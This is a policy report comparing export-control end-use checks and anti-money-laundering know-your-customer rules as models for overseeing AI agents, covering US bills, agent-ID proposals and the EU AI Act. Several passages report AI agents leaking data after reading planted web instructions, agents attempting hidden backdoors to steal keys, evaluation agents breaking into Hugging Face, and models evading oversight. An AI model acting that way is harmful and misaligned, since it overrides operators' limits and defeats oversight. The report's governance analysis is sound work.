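# Export-control end-use checks and anti-money-laundering rules as models for overseeing AI agents

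## Who builds AI agents, and what a customer check is

An AI agent is software in which an AI model uses tools to carry out a task. The model runs code, sends messages, searches websites or edits records, and picks its next step based on the results. Many companies that sell agents do not train the model inside them. They rent it from a model developer such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and the developer often does not know who runs the finished agent or for what purpose. Several proposals would make model developers or cloud companies check their customers. They borrow from export control, from banks' duty to identify and monitor their customers, and from a rule the US Commerce Department proposed in 2024 for identifying cloud customers. All of these involve a know-your-customer (KYC) check, which covers who a customer is and often what the customer wants the service for.

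There is no agreed definition of an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines one broadly, as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 30 prominent products, includes only systems that work with little supervision, break a high-level goal into steps, change something outside the conversation, and cope with loosely specified tasks. The choice of definition matters for any legal duty, because under the broad one a customer check would apply to almost every business that connects a model to its e-mail.

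### The chain from developer to end user

Among the 30 products, Staufer and colleagues found that only the leading AI companies and the Chinese developers ran their own models. Most of the rest relied on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families. The result is a chain that no single company fully controls. As *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) describes it, a developer trains the model, one or more firms adapt it in sequence or in parallel, usually on cloud infrastructure, and a user puts it to work. The chain ends with a recipient, who experiences what the system does but had no part in producing it.

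In a hypothetical but ordinary case, a firm of 40 people rents a model through a cloud platform, adds a network scanner, a library of known attack techniques and a set of instructions, and sells the resulting agent to 300 businesses. The businesses' IT staff use the agent to find weaknesses in their own networks before an intruder does. The firm is the agent builder. The 300 businesses are the model developer's nested customers, meaning customers of a customer, and the developer never deals with them.

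| Link in the chain | Whose identity it knows | Stated purpose | Prompts and outputs | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer, selling directly | The account holder's | What the account holder declared | Yes, call by call | The commands the model produced, not their effects |
| Model developer, selling through a cloud platform | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | No, on Amazon's platform | No |
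| Cloud platform | The agent builder's | What the builder declared | Sometimes, depending on the model | No effects, unless the agent also runs on its machines |
| Agent builder | The 300 businesses' | What each business declared | Yes, if it keeps logs | Whatever its tools record |
| Business customer and its staff, the end users | Its own staff's | Its own reasons | What staff type and get back | Effects on its own network |
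| Outsider whose network the agent reaches | Nobody's | None | No | The incoming traffic |

Even a developer that sells directly sees less than the table might suggest. Anthropic reports that it has no reliable way to group a customer's separate requests into one session of agent activity. It also cannot tell whether a financial trade its model ordered went through, or whether a person later reviewed the output. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for tracing agents, assumes that the model's vendor logs each call with a session identifier, which Anthropic's report calls into question. The two sources otherwise agree that the vendor sees model calls and the account behind them, while the operator controls the tools, the instructions and any filtering before text reaches the model.

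A developer sees even less of its customers when it sells through a cloud platform. Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), rents out other companies' models through a service named Bedrock. According to the service's documentation page *Data protection*, AWS copies each developer's software into accounts run by AWS staff, and the developer cannot reach those accounts, the logs or the customers' prompts. Anthropic makes human review a condition of access to three recent models (Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2), but AWS does the reviewing. As of November 2026, AWS's *Data retention* page said that AWS keeps prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and does not pass them to Anthropic. In June, the page had described a setting under which AWS could share such data with developers; AWS now labels that setting legacy and shares nothing. Neither arrangement was technically necessary. What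 a developer can see of its nested customers depends largely on contracts, and a law could change it.

A reseller may add another layer, because the developer may then bill the reseller instead of the firm. If the firm instead ran an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download, the chain would include a company renting out hardware but no developer with a customer relationship. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) concludes that such a company can probably tell whether a customer is training or running a model, and how much computing power the job uses. The company cannot check finer details without access to the customer's code and data.

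Only the agent builder can see the customers, the prompts and the tools together, but it has to choose to look. AWS, for example, advises builders who use Bedrock to switch on logging of model inputs and outputs. The builder also sees less when customers assemble the agent themselves. Staufer and colleagues examined HubSpot's Breeze, which businesses use to configure agents by filling in templates, and concluded that neither HubSpot nor the business fully sees what the other has contributed.

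Outsiders are in the worst position to identify an agent. In the same index, which describes the market at the end of 2025, 21 of the 30 products had no documented practice of disclosing by default that they were AI. Six presented themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, and only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its web requests cryptographically so that a site could verify where they came from.

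### What a developer's safety framework leaves out

Under their published safety frameworks, the large model developers test new models for dangerous capabilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and add safeguards before release. These frameworks work best if a model's capabilities come mainly from its training. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) lists three ways capabilities can increase after training. Builders can add tools, detailed instructions or several cooperating agents ("systems gain"), use more computing power on each task ("inference gain"), or supply data and equipment that the developer's testers never had ("asset gain").

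The network-testing firm makes gains of each kind. Its scanner and attack library are a systems gain, an overnight run against one network is an inference gain, and a customer's passwords and network maps are a modest asset gain. These gains can have large effects. Goemans and colleagues report that Google DeepMind's Big Sleep, a model joined to a code browser and a debugger, was the first agent of its kind to discover a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's maker. They also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat the generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text. Scaffolds, the code and instructions around a model, cost little compared with training, and anyone can copy a good one once it has been published.

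An agent's permissions matter as much as its capability, and the developer's tests don't cover them at all. An agent that may only list open ports is a different product from one that may log in with stolen credentials, even if both run the same model. Staufer and colleagues therefore warn that documents about the model alone may falsely reassure regulators and buyers. They found agent-specific safety documentation for only four of the 30 products, and no published results of internal safety tests for 25.

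The non-model-gains paper calls for some caution because it was written mostly by Google DeepMind staff, and a model developer has an interest in shifting responsibility to those who build on its models. The paper also concedes that most products built on leading models add nothing dangerous, and that the striking demonstrations mostly used models at or near the frontier, so the model still limits what a builder can achieve. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) adds that some safeguards, such as stopping a model from reproducing sensitive training data, work more reliably in the model than when every builder has to duplicate them. A pre-release assessment gives a rough estimate of how much harm a model could help with, but it is the same whether the buyer builds a language tutor or a network-testing agent.

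### The gatekeeper idea

If the developer cannot learn enough by testing the model, it could try to learn about the customer, as governments already require other businesses to do. In the standard legal version of this idea, from Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986), the law imposes liability on a private party that did not commit the misconduct but could have disrupted it by withholding cooperation. In this report, a gatekeeper is a private company that the law requires to check its customers, such as a bank, an exporter or a cloud provider.

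A gatekeeper's power over a business depends on how much each needs the other. *The New Gatekeepers*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, contrasts auditors, whose clients can take their business elsewhere, with large companies that regulators have told to police their business partners, as Facebook must police app makers. Losing the relationship can be devastating for those partners. Model developers fall somewhere between. Agent builders pay them and can leave, and nine of the products in the 2025 index let users choose among several developers' models. But because nearly the whole market relies on so few model families, a builder refused by all the leading developers would have little left except open-weight models.

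A complete gatekeeper regime has six steps:

1. Identify the customer. The gatekeeper establishes which person or company it is dealing with and, for a company, who ultimately owns or controls it.
2. Learn the purpose. It asks what the customer wants the product for, and who else will use it.
3. Judge the risk. It sorts customers, so that the closest scrutiny falls where harm is likeliest or would be worst.
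4. Monitor. It watches whether later activity fits the stated purpose.
5. Report. It tells a public authority about activity that looks unlawful, or about whole classes of transaction that the law names.
6. Refuse or penalise. It turns the customer away, restricts the service or ends it, and the state can punish both the wrongdoer and a gatekeeper that skipped its duties.

A KYC check in the narrow sense covers the first two steps. Proposals for AI differ a good deal in how many of the other steps they include. Heim and colleagues would have companies that supply computing power keep records, verify what customers do and cut off those who break the rules. They compare these companies to airlines, which must verify passengers' identities and in some cases deny boarding. They also want the companies to secure AI systems against theft, which is useful but is not a customer check.

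Every step takes resources, and the early ones achieve little without the later ones. A commentary from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, lists the conditions that would justify a know-your-customer (KYC) mandate. Some class of transactions must carry a heightened risk of crime, and other remedies must be inadequate. Knowing more about the customer must help, and the business doing the checks must be able to identify risky transactions precisely without misusing the information it collects. Detection must also lead to enforcement that serves the public. Cato doubts that most of these conditions hold for AI. It asks, for example, how a developer would distinguish risky cyber work from routine patching. But it accepts checks when a developer gives a few partners early access to its most capable systems.

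Export controls are meant to keep weapons, and civilian goods and technology with military uses, away from hostile governments, weapons programmes and other barred users. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on civilian and dual-use goods. Exporters are legally responsible for knowing what they ship, where it is going, who will use it and for what. Concern about an item's destination and use continues after the first sale, because a foreign buyer might pass it on.

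Anti-money-laundering rules aim to stop criminals from passing their proceeds through the financial system and terrorists from raising and moving money. The rules require banks and other financial institutions to verify identities, keep records and act against illicit flows, under standards that governments coordinate internationally. A bank's duty covers its relationship with the customer and lasts as long as the account stays open.

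### Identity, intent and behaviour

Arguments about customer checks tend to conflate who the customer is, what the customer intends, and what the agent does. Each requires different evidence. Company records and identity documents help establish identity. Intent has to be inferred from a signed statement, a contract or a track record. Establishing the agent's behaviour requires logs or a witness at the receiving end.

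The Cato Institute describes two users who enter the same prompt to map a network's exposed services. One belongs to a team testing a rural hospital system's defences with its consent, and the other belongs to a ransomware gang. Nobody could tell them apart from the prompt alone. Cato concludes that a customer check would select for candour more than for criminality, because honest firms would tell the truth and criminals would imitate them. This argument is persuasive against a questionnaire that nobody verifies, but weaker where the gatekeeper can ask the hospital whether it hired the testers.

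A customer can also pass every check and still cause harm. Chocron and colleagues describe two cases in which the operator is honest. In one, a price-monitoring agent overwhelms another company's servers because of a configuration error. In the other, a browsing agent starts leaking data after reading a malicious instruction on a web page. In the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the agents came from OpenAI's own evaluation, so there was no outside customer to check.

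A developer's records are also not enough to establish what an agent did. Anthropic had its model rate the risk of 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents, and one of the groups rated riskiest consisted of attempts to build hidden backdoors for stealing access keys. Anthropic believes that many of the apparent data thefts in its sample were tests, but it could not confirm this from its own records.

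Identity can mean the customer's or the agent's. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a persistent identifier for each running copy of an agent and a record that links each copy to the people answerable for it. Without the identifier, investigators cannot separate the actions of identical copies. Chocron and colleagues try to trace an agent's behaviour back to a customer. An authorised investigator plants a distinctive phrase where the agent will read it, and the vendor searches its logs for that phrase within a narrow time window. The search leads only to the account that paid for the model calls. For the network-testing agent, that would normally be the 40-person firm's account, and only the firm's records could show which of its 300 customers gave the order.

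## What has been proposed for agents built on other companies' models

Three House bills of 2026 are relevant to agents built on other companies' models, but none would require a model developer to identify its customers. The Stop Rogue AI Act concerns agents running on an organisation's own network. Under the FRONTIER Act and the AI Incident Reporting Act, companies that train or retrain powerful models would mostly have to assess those models and report incidents. Researchers have gone further and proposed identifiers that would trace an agent to a responsible person.

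None of the three bills had become law by December 2026. Any that Congress does not pass by early January will lapse, and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them under new leadership. Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). The law firm Crowell & Moring sees bipartisan interest in several areas but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain while different parties hold Congress and the White House (*Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, 2026).

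### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a Republican, announced this bill on 9 September 2026, two months after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. It would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, to write guidance for organisations that have agents on their systems. The sponsors' press release, from the office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), describes guidance on four tasks:

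- keeping a continuous inventory of every agent on the organisation's systems;
- verifying who built and who operates each agent, with evidence beyond the vendor's word;
- monitoring agents in real time for data theft, for behaviour outside approved limits and for prompt injection, in which text that an agent reads contains malicious instructions;
- allowing, denying or revoking an agent's access at any time.

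NIST would have a year after enactment to finish the standards, which would also cover tamper-proof logs of what agents do, according to Axios's *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026).

Under this proposal, the organisation that hosts the agent does the checking. In the network-testing example, each of the firm's 300 customers would list the agent, confirm that the firm built it and monitor what it did. An agent that failed the check would lose its access. The model developer would have no role, and the firm would not have to check its customers.

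The guidance would be voluntary for most organisations. Federal suppliers are the exception, but the two accounts differ on how binding it would be for them. Gottheimer's office says the bill would require contractors and agencies to build the safeguards into how they buy and deploy agents, while Axios writes that it would "push" contractors bidding for new deals to meet the standards. Even the weaker version could matter to agent builders, because a firm that wants federal business would need to prove its identity in whatever form NIST chose.

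The bill's corporate supporters include Palo Alto Networks, GoDaddy and Infoblox. These companies sell network security or internet naming services and would probably find customers for the tools such standards call for. Infoblox praises discovery standards built on the domain name system, which is its own line of business.

It is unclear whether the bill has been formally introduced. Axios expected its introduction on 3 September, and Gottheimer's office gave the date as 9 September. A week later, WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* listed it among bills that lawmakers had announced but not formally introduced. In mid-November, Crowell & Moring described it only as proposed.

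Other bills would put more pressure on the builders. Axios reports that Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill directing the Federal Trade Commission to create independent bodies that vet vendors of AI agents and assess their security practices. Two bills listed by Crowell & Moring, the AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act, would let plaintiffs hold an agent's operators and developers liable for hacking incidents. Such liability would give a model developer a reason to check its customers even if no statute required it to.

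### Identifiers for agents

Alan Chan and various co-authors have written the fullest proposals for what a standard could check to verify who operates an agent. *Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) proposes agent identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to learn where, why, how and by whom agents are used.

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) develops the first of these ideas. An ID would belong to a single running instance of a system, such as one chat session, much as a registration number belongs to one Boeing 747. Anyone dealing with that instance could look up information about it. The paper starts from three situations in which people now lack this information: a user cannot verify whether a system has a safety certification, an investigator does not know whom to investigate after an incident, and nobody knows whom to contact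 to shut down a system that has gone wrong.

The paper sketches an implementation in which the deployer, the company running the system for its users, issues the IDs. In the network-testing example, that would be the 40-person firm. A hospital that saw unexplained scans could read the ID and contact the firm, which could then match the instance to one of its 300 customers. A search of the model developer's logs, by contrast, would identify only the firm's account.

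Demand for IDs would come from the people and services that agents deal with. A payment service could turn away agents without an ID, or limit what they may do. Chan, Kolt and colleagues think IDs are most justified where a system could have a large effect on the world, such as by making financial transactions or contacting real people.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) places identifiers in a larger set of shared protocols outside the agent, which the paper compares to HTTPS, the protocol that secures web traffic. It separates the ID from identity binding, which ties an agent or its actions to a person or company that the law can hold responsible, and from certification, which provides assurance about an agent's properties. The separation helps in judging such schemes, because an ID bound to nobody can distinguish two copies of an agent but gives an investigator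 no one to question. Binding requires somebody to check a real identity, so the scheme still needs a customer check.

The main difficulty is adoption. A malicious operator would leave the ID off, and a website gains little by refusing unlabelled agents while most legitimate agents also carry no signature, as the 2025 index showed. Identifiers also create records of what people do through their agents, and *Visibility into AI Agents* discusses the resulting risks of privacy loss and concentrated power. These are still research proposals, although NIST could adopt parts of them if the Stop Rogue AI Act or a similar bill passed.

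### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, starts with the companies that train models. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It sets duties in tiers, and each tier in this table also carries the duties of the tiers above it. The revenue and spending figures are totals over 36 months.

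| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Anyone who trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations | Publish a report on each new model; report critical safety incidents, usually within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a risk framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the Commerce Department |
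| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Submit to continuing assessment by a verification organisation that the government licenses |

A firm that only rents a model is in none of these tiers. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, writes that companies using AI tools built by others would carry the "lightest requirements", but the bill as introduced gives them no regular duties. The bill does contain a kind of identity check, which would require a privately held large developer to tell the Commerce Department who owns 5% or more of it, or has done so in the previous five years. The developer would still have no duty to find out who owns the companies that build agents on its model.

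It is less clear which rules apply to builders that retrain a model. The 10²⁶ figure covers both the original training run and any later fine-tuning (further training on a smaller set of data) that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". On one reading, a small firm that lightly fine-tunes a frontier model has trained a frontier model itself. It would then have to make the public reports and incident notices required of the lowest tier, which has no minimum revenue. On another reading, the wording only requires the original developer to count its own later fine-tuning.

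The bill comes closest to controlling customers through its emergency power. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and could limit the order to particular persons or categories of persons, uses or channels of access. For example, an order might forbid a developer to serve network-testing firms that buy through cloud platforms. The developer would need to know which customers those were in order to comply, but the bill does not require it to find out in advance. A provisional order would last at most 45 days and a final one 90 days, unless the Secretary renewed it. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violations could lead to prison.

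These powers cover only catastrophic risks, which the bill defines as foreseeable and material risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. If one of the 300 customers used the network-testing agent to rob a competitor, the harm would almost certainly fall far below that threshold.

The bill would still move developers' safety frameworks closer to covering what agent builders add to a model, the gap that Goemans and colleagues pointed out. Under the bill, deploying a model includes making it available for "combination with other software". A large developer's framework would therefore have to address foreseeable catastrophic risks from what builders do with the model, except where the model did not materially contribute to the harm. Adding a feature to a model could also require a new assessment.

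A developer could meet all of this through testing, without learning who its customers are. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025) takes the same approach. Signatories that develop the most capable models commit to evaluating them with tools and scaffolding like those expected in use. Such tests give a better estimate of what a typical builder could achieve, but they cannot identify which builders are atypical.

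State law could fill some of the gap. The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers for outside auditing, incident reporting or transparency about catastrophic risk, but it expressly lets states regulate those who deploy or use AI systems. A state could therefore require agent builders to check their own customers. The bill does not list customer checks by model developers as a barred subject either, though a developer would probably argue that they amount to a condition on releasing its model.

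The bill may change. In September, Saxena reported that Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. By 1 December, Lau and colleagues had cited a Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead without Obernolte. Her version would override only state AI laws that are less strict than the federal one, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build new models. None of the reported changes concerns customers or agent builders.

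### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (H.R. 9477) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 25 June 2026. Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce would designate the models that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Their developers would have to report certain events within seven days of when they knew, or reasonably believed, that the events had occurred.

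Reportable events include a model's attempts to evade oversight or gain unauthorised access, the theft of its parameters, and capabilities that could materially help with serious cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Developers would also have to report near misses, in which only luck prevented such an event. One of the bill's examples of luck is the "absence of capability or intent on the part of a user". To recognise such a case, a developer would need some idea of who the user was and what they wanted.

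The bill would not require a developer to ask about its nested customers, and the reporting duty includes no monitoring, so a developer that knows nothing about those customers would have nothing to report about them. A report would name any known or suspected "threat actor", which might be a customer, but it would mainly be about the model. A bank's suspicious-activity report, by contrast, is about a customer's transactions.

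The bill also covers any company that fine-tunes a designated model, or otherwise alters its parameters, enough to cross a threshold that the Secretary sets. A builder that only adds a scanner and a library of attack techniques is not covered, because it has not altered any parameters. A developer that failed to report could face a penalty of up to $2 million a day. In return for candid reporting, the government generally could not use the information in a report to regulate the developer or bring an enforcement action against it.

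The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee. In July, LegiScan's page *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) still listed Moran as the bill's only sponsor. He has since become a co-chair of a bipartisan House caucus on AI safety which, according to Lau and colleagues, plans to help write AI bills.

### The European rule

In the European Union, by contrast, the AI Act has required providers of general-purpose models since August 2025 to give documentation to companies that intend to integrate the model into their own systems. The documentation must explain the model's capabilities and limitations well enough for those companies to meet their own legal duties. Among other things, it covers the model's intended tasks, the acceptable-use policy, the technical means of integration, and the type and origin of the training data. The European Commission can fine a provider that breaches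 this duty up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

Information therefore passes from the developer to the companies that build on its model. The network-testing firm would learn what the model can do and what the developer forbids, but the developer would learn nothing about the firm's 300 customers. The Act is based on the assumption that the company closest to the final use can best manage the risks of that use if it has good information about the model. That is reasonable when the builder is honest, but the same information makes misuse easier for a dishonest one.

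Under the Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, an organisation that uses a system must tell the system's provider about serious incidents. The provider of an agent would usually be its builder, so the model developer might not be told. Developers of models with systemic risk must assess and reduce that risk and report serious incidents to the authorities. These obligations give developers a reason to pay attention to what builders do, but don't require developers to identify the builders.

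The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 also give a rule of thumb for the fine-tuning question that the FRONTIER Act leaves open. A company that modifies a model becomes a model provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used for the original training. Few agent builders will use anywhere near that much.

### The case against broad customer checks

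The Cato Institute treats its conditions for a know-your-customer mandate as premises and argues against each in turn. It starts from the view that Americans may generally do business with each other and decide what records to keep, so anyone who wants an exception must justify it. Cato tests the premises on a hypothetical in which Company X wants an enterprise contract with Lab Y, and the law requires the lab to track customers' cyber work. The lab asks how many accounts the company wants, what share of them will do cyber tasks and what those tasks are, and it keeps the company's logs for at least 30 days.

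The supporters of the various bills have not answered Cato directly, but several of their arguments bear on the same premises.

**Some class of transactions is especially risky.** Because risky cyber work is hard to tell from routine work, Cato expects that a lab facing penalties for missing a dangerous customer would flag every doubtful case. Some firms would then avoid security work, leaving fewer people to work on defence. On the related worry about small companies, backers of the FRONTIER Act argue in a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office that tying duties to large development spending spares smaller innovators needless red tape. Spending is easy to measure, but it only determines which developers have duties, not which of their customers deserve a closer look. Chan and colleagues come closer to answering that by singling out kinds of action, such as moving money, because an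 action is easier to recognise than a line of business.

**Other remedies are inadequate.** Cato would first try heavier penalties, better-funded enforcement and support for good security practice, and it complains that nobody has tested these rigorously. But it later weakens its case for heavier penalties by warning that investigators may waste resources on foreign offenders in places where American subpoenas have little effect. Heavier American penalties would do little to deter those offenders, whereas a gatekeeper can refuse them service. Good security practice is a sounder alternative, and the Stop Rogue AI Act is largely an attempt to spread it.

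Cato questions whether knowing more about customers helps. It cites banking, where it says costly mass reporting has led to few investigations. How far that record counts against customer checks, rather than mass reporting, depends on the details of the banking rules.

**Verification may not show the gatekeeper which customers are dangerous.** Supporters of the Stop Rogue AI Act want verification, the natural reply to Cato's example of the hospital's testers and the ransomware gang. In the release from Gottheimer's office, GoDaddy's chief legal officer calls for open standards that would show which agent is acting, who is behind it and whether its credentials are valid. Checking credentials would expose a false name but not a real company's bad intentions. Cato adds that a determined offender could spread the work over several accounts or switch to an open-weight model.

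Cato's strongest argument is that the collected information might not be safe. Company X's description of its cyber tasks could reveal its product plans or its clients' unpatched vulnerabilities. Combined across thousands of customers, such records would be a searchable account of who is probing which systems and where the weak points are, which a thief or a disloyal employee could use to choose targets. Regulators who found AI logs useful could also ask to extend the storage period to five years, which is how long American banks must keep comparable records. Cato also expects that many security researchers, academics and journalists, who routinely ask models how exploits work, would stop asking or move to foreign and open-weight tools if they knew that the government might review their questions.

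Cato does not estimate how many researchers would be put off, and it overstates how new the logs would be, since Amazon already stores some customers' prompts and outputs. A mandate could still cause such logs to be kept longer and reveal more, above all by linking each customer to a stated purpose. The risk depends a good deal on how the check is designed. Under the Stop Rogue AI Act, each organisation would presumably keep the inventory of its own agents, which would avoid one large store at the developer. The AI Incident Reporting Act would exempt reports from public-records laws and have the Commerce Department set up procedures to protect them, but a government file of known weaknesses would also be a target.

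Cato doubts that enforcement will follow and serve the public, because the agencies likely to do the work are short of money and staff. They might avoid the hardest cases and pursue start-ups, which find compliance costs harder to bear. That would protect established AI companies from competition. Cato also fears that broad checks might gradually and quietly turn AI developers into agents of the government, a status the Treasury can already give banks for some purposes.

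Most of these objections don't hold for early access given to a few partners, the one setting where Cato accepts checks. The lab chooses the partners and can verify each one, early access is itself the risky class of transaction, so nobody has to define one, and the records cover only a few organisations that applied. The 40-person network-testing firm would fall outside this exception as long as it rented a generally available model. If it applied for early access to a more capable one, even Cato would want the lab to know who the firm was.

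## End-user certificates and end-use checks in US export control

Exporters of sensitive goods already have a duty much like the one Cato would accept for early access to a powerful model, and it extends beyond the buyer to the end user. US officials can later visit the end user and inspect the goods. They make few such visits, and two audits in 2026 found serious faults in how BIS selects and follows up on them.

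A hypothetical order shows how the steps fit together. A manufacturer in Ohio wants to sell a five-axis machine tool for $600,000 to a distributor in Dubai, which will pass it on to a local workshop that makes replacement parts for airliners. The same machine could cut parts for missiles or uranium-enrichment centrifuges. The workshop is the end user and, from the manufacturer's point of view, a nested customer.

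### From order to licence

The manufacturer first classifies the machine. The Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers, list controlled items, each with a code and the reasons for control. Precise five-axis machine tools fall under entry 2B001, for reasons that include national security and nuclear proliferation, and those reasons trigger a licence requirement for the United Arab Emirates. Exporters normally classify items themselves. If they conclude that they need no licence, they certify this in their export filing. A company in doubt can ask BIS to classify the item. BIS processed 3,700 such requests in 2023, according to *Export Controls* (2025), a report by GAO, Congress's audit agency.

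Because this machine needs a licence, the manufacturer has to collect evidence about the deal. The main document is the end-user statement, in which the buyer declares who will use the item and for what. For an order like this one, it is usually a standard BIS form that both the distributor and the workshop sign. They describe their business, state whether the workshop will use the machine or resell it, and promise to report any change and not to re-export the machine without permission. This gives the manufacturer a direct commitment from the workshop, with which it has no contract. For many licensed exports to China, the Chinese commerce ministry has to issue the statement.

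*BIS's “Know Your Customer” Guidance and Red Flags*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), explains how exporters should act when a rule depends on what they know. Under the guidance, an exporter may rely on what its customer tells it and repeat it in official filings, unless a red flag obliges the exporter to verify it. Misrepresenting or concealing a material fact is illegal in licence applications and all other export control documents.

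The manufacturer also checks everyone in the deal against the government's public lists. The Entity List covers parties that the government reasonably believes are involved, or pose a significant risk of becoming involved, in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy. The Unverified List contains foreign parties whose legitimacy BIS could not confirm through an end-use check.

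This kind of screening catches only listed names. In September 2025 BIS published a rule extending its restrictions to affiliates of certain listed companies, but then paused it (Miller & Chevalier, *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update*, 2026). BIS's own search tools have also been poor. Some fields in its licensing database required an exact match, so a search for "Inc." could miss a company entered as "Incorporated", according to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' majority staff report *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia’s War in Ukraine* (2024).

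The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) passes most licence applications to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State, and each recommends approving the application, denying it or returning it without action. If they disagree, the case goes to an interagency dispute process. Energy Department officials told GAO that they did not always know when BIS had written a background report on a foreign buyer, because BIS stores those reports on a separate classified site. BIS also acknowledged removing conditions from five licences after the agencies had agreed on those conditions, but said they were redundant or irrelevant to the deal. In calendar 2025 BIS processed about 30,500 applications in an average of 62 days, according to its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025.

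Before deciding on a licence, BIS can send an official to the workshop to check whether the end user exists and is a plausible buyer of such a machine. BIS carried out only 54 of these pre-licence checks worldwide in fiscal 2025, roughly one for every 560 applications, so it almost always decides from documents and intelligence alone. The year's other 1,786 end-use checks took place after shipment.

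### What an exporter is taken to know

Many export rules apply only if the exporter knows a particular fact, such as that a machine is bound for a missile programme. If knowledge meant certainty, exporters could protect themselves by asking no questions. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore defines knowledge in its regulations to include "an awareness of a high probability" that a circumstance exists or will occur. Investigators can infer that awareness when a person consciously disregards known facts or wilfully avoids learning others.

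A red flag is a sign that a transaction may be improper. The Dubai workshop might turn down installation and training, which few buyers of a $600,000 machine would do, or its website might show that it has only repaired cars. The manufacturer would then have to ask about the end use, the end user and the final destination. If the answers settled the doubt, it could go ahead. Otherwise it should drop the sale or take the matter to BIS. The guidance also warns exporters not to "self-blind" by cutting off information about a customer. A manager who told the sales team to stop reporting awkward details would create evidence of wilful avoidance.

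BIS can impose civil fines on a strict-liability basis, so an exporter can be fined for a violation it did not know about. The 2018 export control law sets the maximum fine at $300,000, before adjustment for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. BIS told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that a knowing violation would probably bring a higher penalty.

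The same Senate report concluded in December 2024 that BIS had charged too few companies with knowing violations, and urged it to bring such charges when companies failed to investigate red flags. Seven months later Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, settled with BIS for $95 million over exports to Chinese parties on the Entity List. It was part of a $140 million resolution with BIS and the Justice Department that included a guilty plea. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes the settlement as an escalation, because BIS relied on what the exporter had reason to know, including what it was aware was highly probable, and not just on what it actually knew.

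BIS publishes a manual of good practice but doesn't require any particular compliance programme, so companies decide how they will notice red flags. The Senate staff found that programmes at four large US chip makers (AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments) all fell short of the manual. From fiscal 2022 to May 2024, BIS reviewed the programmes of only four semiconductor-related companies. Its officials argued that voluntary cooperation works better than a detailed rule, partly because manufacturers and distributors run different kinds of businesses.

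BIS can also remove doubt about what an exporter knew by notifying it directly. The regulations allow BIS to inform a named exporter that it needs a licence for particular items, customers or destinations, even where the published list requires none. This "is informed" letter binds the company that receives it, and BIS does not have to issue a general rule first. BIS used one in April 2025 to stop Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China without a licence. In a milder letter, BIS only warns the exporter that a customer may be diverting goods, and the exporter cannot later claim to have missed that red flag.

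### Shipment and the visit afterwards

Once the manufacturer has the licence, it files the shipment details electronically, puts a notice on the invoice about the limits on re-export, and keeps its records. These rules cover goods, software and technology that change hands. BIS has separately addressed the case of customers who rent computing power abroad and never take delivery of a chip.

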